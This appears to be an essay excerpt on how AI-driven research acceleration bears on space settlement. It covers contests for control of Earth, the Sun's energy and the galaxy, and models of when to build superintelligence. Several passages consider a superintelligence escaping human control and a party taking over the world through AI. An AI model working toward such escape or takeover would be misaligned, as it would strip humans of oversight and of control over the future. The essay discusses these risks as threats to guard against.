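The case for such an early date rests on how fast AI could speed up research. In 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill estimated that the number of AI systems developers could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year. The computing power for running them was growing 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it could run about ten times as many equally able systems as the year before. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so once AI matched human researchers, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

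Technological progress would grow more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and often duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI reaches human level.

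The allowance for experiments is a guess, and interstellar probes may need a larger one than most technologies because their flight tests take so long. A group in a hurry could skip the tests, launch many probes of different designs and accept that most would fail.

Robots that build factories and more robots would turn the designs into hardware. Moorhouse and MacAskill think output might then double every few years, or even every few months. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century above 50%, and consider it quite possible that one will start in the next ten years. If they are right, many people alive today could face the decision whether to expand into space quickly or wait.

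### Contests for Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

Jordan Stone, who would ban interstellar travel until people have solved its dangers, thinks someone may take control of the long-term future well before the first interstellar launch. He divides the competition for control into three stages. First, someone might dominate Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, someone might dominate the solar system by surrounding the Sun with energy collectors. The competition moves on to the galaxy only if nobody does that either.

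Stone guesses that the contest for Earth will settle about 70% of the long-term future and the contest for the Sun's energy about 30%, which leaves almost nothing for the contest for the galaxy. He also guesses that work on the collectors could start between 2035 and 2060, and he expects construction to take between 20 and 60 years. A reader questioned the construction range and calculated that a million-tonne mining colony that doubled in size every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. Stone agreed that his range was subjective.

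Stone considers the contest for the galaxy the least important because whoever controls the Sun's energy can control the launches. Suppose one group immediately sends a ship to Alpha Centauri, while another first builds collectors around the Sun. The second group can soon launch many more ships, and it may also be able to stop the first group's ship. If that ship relies on lasers at home to push it and later to slow it down, the owners of the collectors could block the beam, and the ship would fly past its target.

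A small head start could decide who captures most of the Sun's energy, because solar collectors power the mining that supplies material for more collectors. In Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan, miners extract 99% of the material in the last four years. By Stone's figures, a project that began with $500 million of equipment would have about 80 times its original collector area after four years, so a rival starting then would have to spend $40 billion to match it. An asteroid-mining company might disguise the early stages as ordinary business. Stone gives the disguise about a 20% chance of working, and only for a short time.

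His readers doubted that anyone could get so far ahead. One argued that every country with the technology would start growing at once, because none would risk falling a year behind. Another pointed out that most of the technology doesn't exist, and that developing it quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could hide. A third thought Earth had so much room for growth that one party could become dominant without going into space. Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures support this, since humanity produces only about 0.01% as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight. If the third reader is right, control of AI on Earth matters even more than Stone's 70% implies, and space law matters less.

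### Whether AI makes early rules pointless

In an online discussion of space governance, one critic argued that superintelligence would make today's work on the subject worthless. No treaty would bind a superintelligence that escaped human control, and one that served people well would quickly surpass all their earlier thinking about space. For example, if a self-sustaining Mars settlement would take 80 years to build by ordinary means and superintelligence arrived after 60, the AI might redo those 60 years of progress within five.

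The defender of space governance in that exchange agreed that space will matter greatly this century only if AI transforms the world, and he was less enthusiastic about long-term space governance than about making AI safe. But he thought there was some chance, "not quite zero", that conclusions people reached before that happened would still make a difference.

A better reply is that people can leave the decision to wiser successors only if nobody makes it first. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a temporary agreement to send no settlement probes beyond the solar system, to give people time to ask superintelligent AI how to govern settlement. Without such an agreement, the AI's advice might come after the first launch. The critic also acknowledged that AI might tell people how to reach their goals without making them care about anyone else, and that work on moral concern might have to start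 earlier for that reason.

Treaties also take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed up the governments that have to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill expected in 2025 that countries would make major new agreements about space by around 2027. The last significant agreement, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, has hardly changed in almost 60 years, so rules that governments write soon could still be in force when AI makes settlement possible.

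That record is weak evidence that a launch ban would hold, because no country has yet had much to gain from seizing another world. A country with a billion times as much energy as its rivals could ignore any rule. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that if an exclusive grab plainly breaks the law, other countries are more likely to intervene while they are still strong enough. They would have to notice the grab in time, so the law would need inspectors at large mining operations as well as at launch sites.

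Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a clause has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a premature launch, and that the extra time to think would make the future 1% better. The expected gain is a millionth of the future's value, as much as the expansion of the universe removes in 5,500 years. Almost any effort is worthwhile by that standard, so the clause should be compared with other work the same people could do. If a takeover would ruin the whole future, and they could instead cut its chance by a tenth of a percentage point, they would gain a thousand times as much. A clause that takes a few days to draft may still be worth adding to a treaty, but a long campaign for it could be a poor use of scarce experts' time.

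### What slowing AI would cost

If space settlement has to wait for superintelligence, slowing AI also delays settlement. As in Bostrom's 2003 argument, safety easily outweighs this delay. By Ord's estimate of how quickly galaxies are receding out of reach, a ten-year slowdown is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by more than one in 550 million.

People alive today could lose much more. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to about 620 million in ten years. He expects superintelligence to bring medicine that could prevent most such deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and asks how long the patient should wait for a safer operation. The best wait in his simplest model is

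(1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)),

where p is the chance that launching now would kill everyone, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40 and m₁ at 1 in 1,400. The formula then gives these waits:

| Risk of launching now | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
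|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When safety improves very slowly, waiting usually gains too little to justify the deaths. When it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

The model's constant death rate overstates the case for hurrying, even for someone who cares only about existing people. A rate of 1 in 40 per year gives the right average for remaining life, but it means that 2.5% of people die in the first year. The real figure is about 0.8%, because many living people are young and will die much later. With the real rate, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to roughly eight to eleven years, depending on how quickly deaths increase as today's population ages.

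The answer changes again when future generations count. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the other catastrophes that could happen during the wait. His rule is to launch when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the yearly risk from those other catastrophes, which matches the earlier rule for ending a period of thought. The next table applies the different downsides of waiting to the same case, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year.

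| What waiting costs | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Only the receding galaxies | 176 years |
| A 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of another existential catastrophe | 29 years |
| Deaths of existing people at today's rate | 8 to 11 years |
| Deaths at the rate in Bostrom's model | 8 months |

The 176-year figure isn't realistic, because safety is very unlikely to improve at a steady rate for that long. But the table shows why people who agree about the dangers of AI can disagree about its pace. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. People alive today would also disagree about the date. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable.

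Bostrom's fuller models let the pace of safety work vary. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours getting there quickly and then pausing, often for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A breakthrough against ageing would justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year wait does now.

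In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom, replying to a reader, said he would not argue that the paper's approach of counting only existing people is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. He had planned a matching analysis of existential risk but set it aside, and says it might never get done. Without that analysis, the paper cannot show whether slowing AI would be better overall.

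### A ten-year slowdown and a 90-day wait

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes a co-author as saying that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year. By Ord's count, the ten-year delay would put about 30 galaxies out of reach. The 620 million deaths during the delay matter much more, though weaker AI might improve medicine enough to prevent some of them.

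The plan would delay the question of space by less than ten years. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year during the slowdown. If energy use grew as fast, in about 13 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Companies would want to collect energy in space well before then, so Stone's contest for the Sun could begin while the deal was still holding superintelligence back. A slowdown of this kind would need rules about space resources in its first years.

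A much shorter pause would be easier to justify. Suppose AI companies had to wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even if that delayed superintelligence by the full 90 days, it would put less than one galaxy out of reach. About 15 million people would die in that time. But if the risk of launching were 20% and fell by 10% a year, 90 days of safety work would reduce it by about half a percentage point, equivalent to saving some 40 million of the eight billion people alive. On those figures, supporters could justify the wait by its benefit to people alive today, without an argument about galaxies.

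These sums leave out the ways a pause can go wrong, of which Bostrom lists more than a dozen. Work might move to secret projects or less cooperative countries, and enforcement might push the world towards totalitarianism. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance explosively when the pause ended. Hanson objects to a long reflection on similar grounds, since a pause on AI and a pause on launches both need an authority strong enough to stop everyone.

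### Choices that keep the launch open

A clause on travel beyond the solar system would protect the launch decision most directly, but someone who gives no weight to the distant future has little reason to want one. Limits on claiming asteroids or the Sun's energy also serve a nearer-term purpose, because a country or company that took most of the solar system's energy could dominate everyone on Earth even if it never sent a probe to another star.

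Such limits would be easier to agree on before large companies depend on their claims. US law and the Artemis Accords already let companies mine asteroids. Some lawyers argue that this breaks the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids countries to appropriate any part of space. Stone adds that building collectors around the Sun is currently legal. Governments could license both activities for fixed terms, which would let the industry grow without making the first claims permanent.

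If Stone is even roughly right about the contest for Earth, preventing a takeover there would do more to keep the launch open than any space law. People can also support this without having an opinion about space. MacAskill suggests that AI systems should refuse requests to help with a coup, and that armed forces should get their AI from several providers. Someone who cares only about the next ten years has good reason to support both measures, as well as testing AI before release and slowing its development if the tests go badly.

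Governments could also lose the choice by accident, without launching anything, if they signed a treaty that could never be changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that AI could one day enforce treaties indefinitely, even after every party regrets them. A space treaty enforced this way would need an amendment process, as would a nightwatchman's code.
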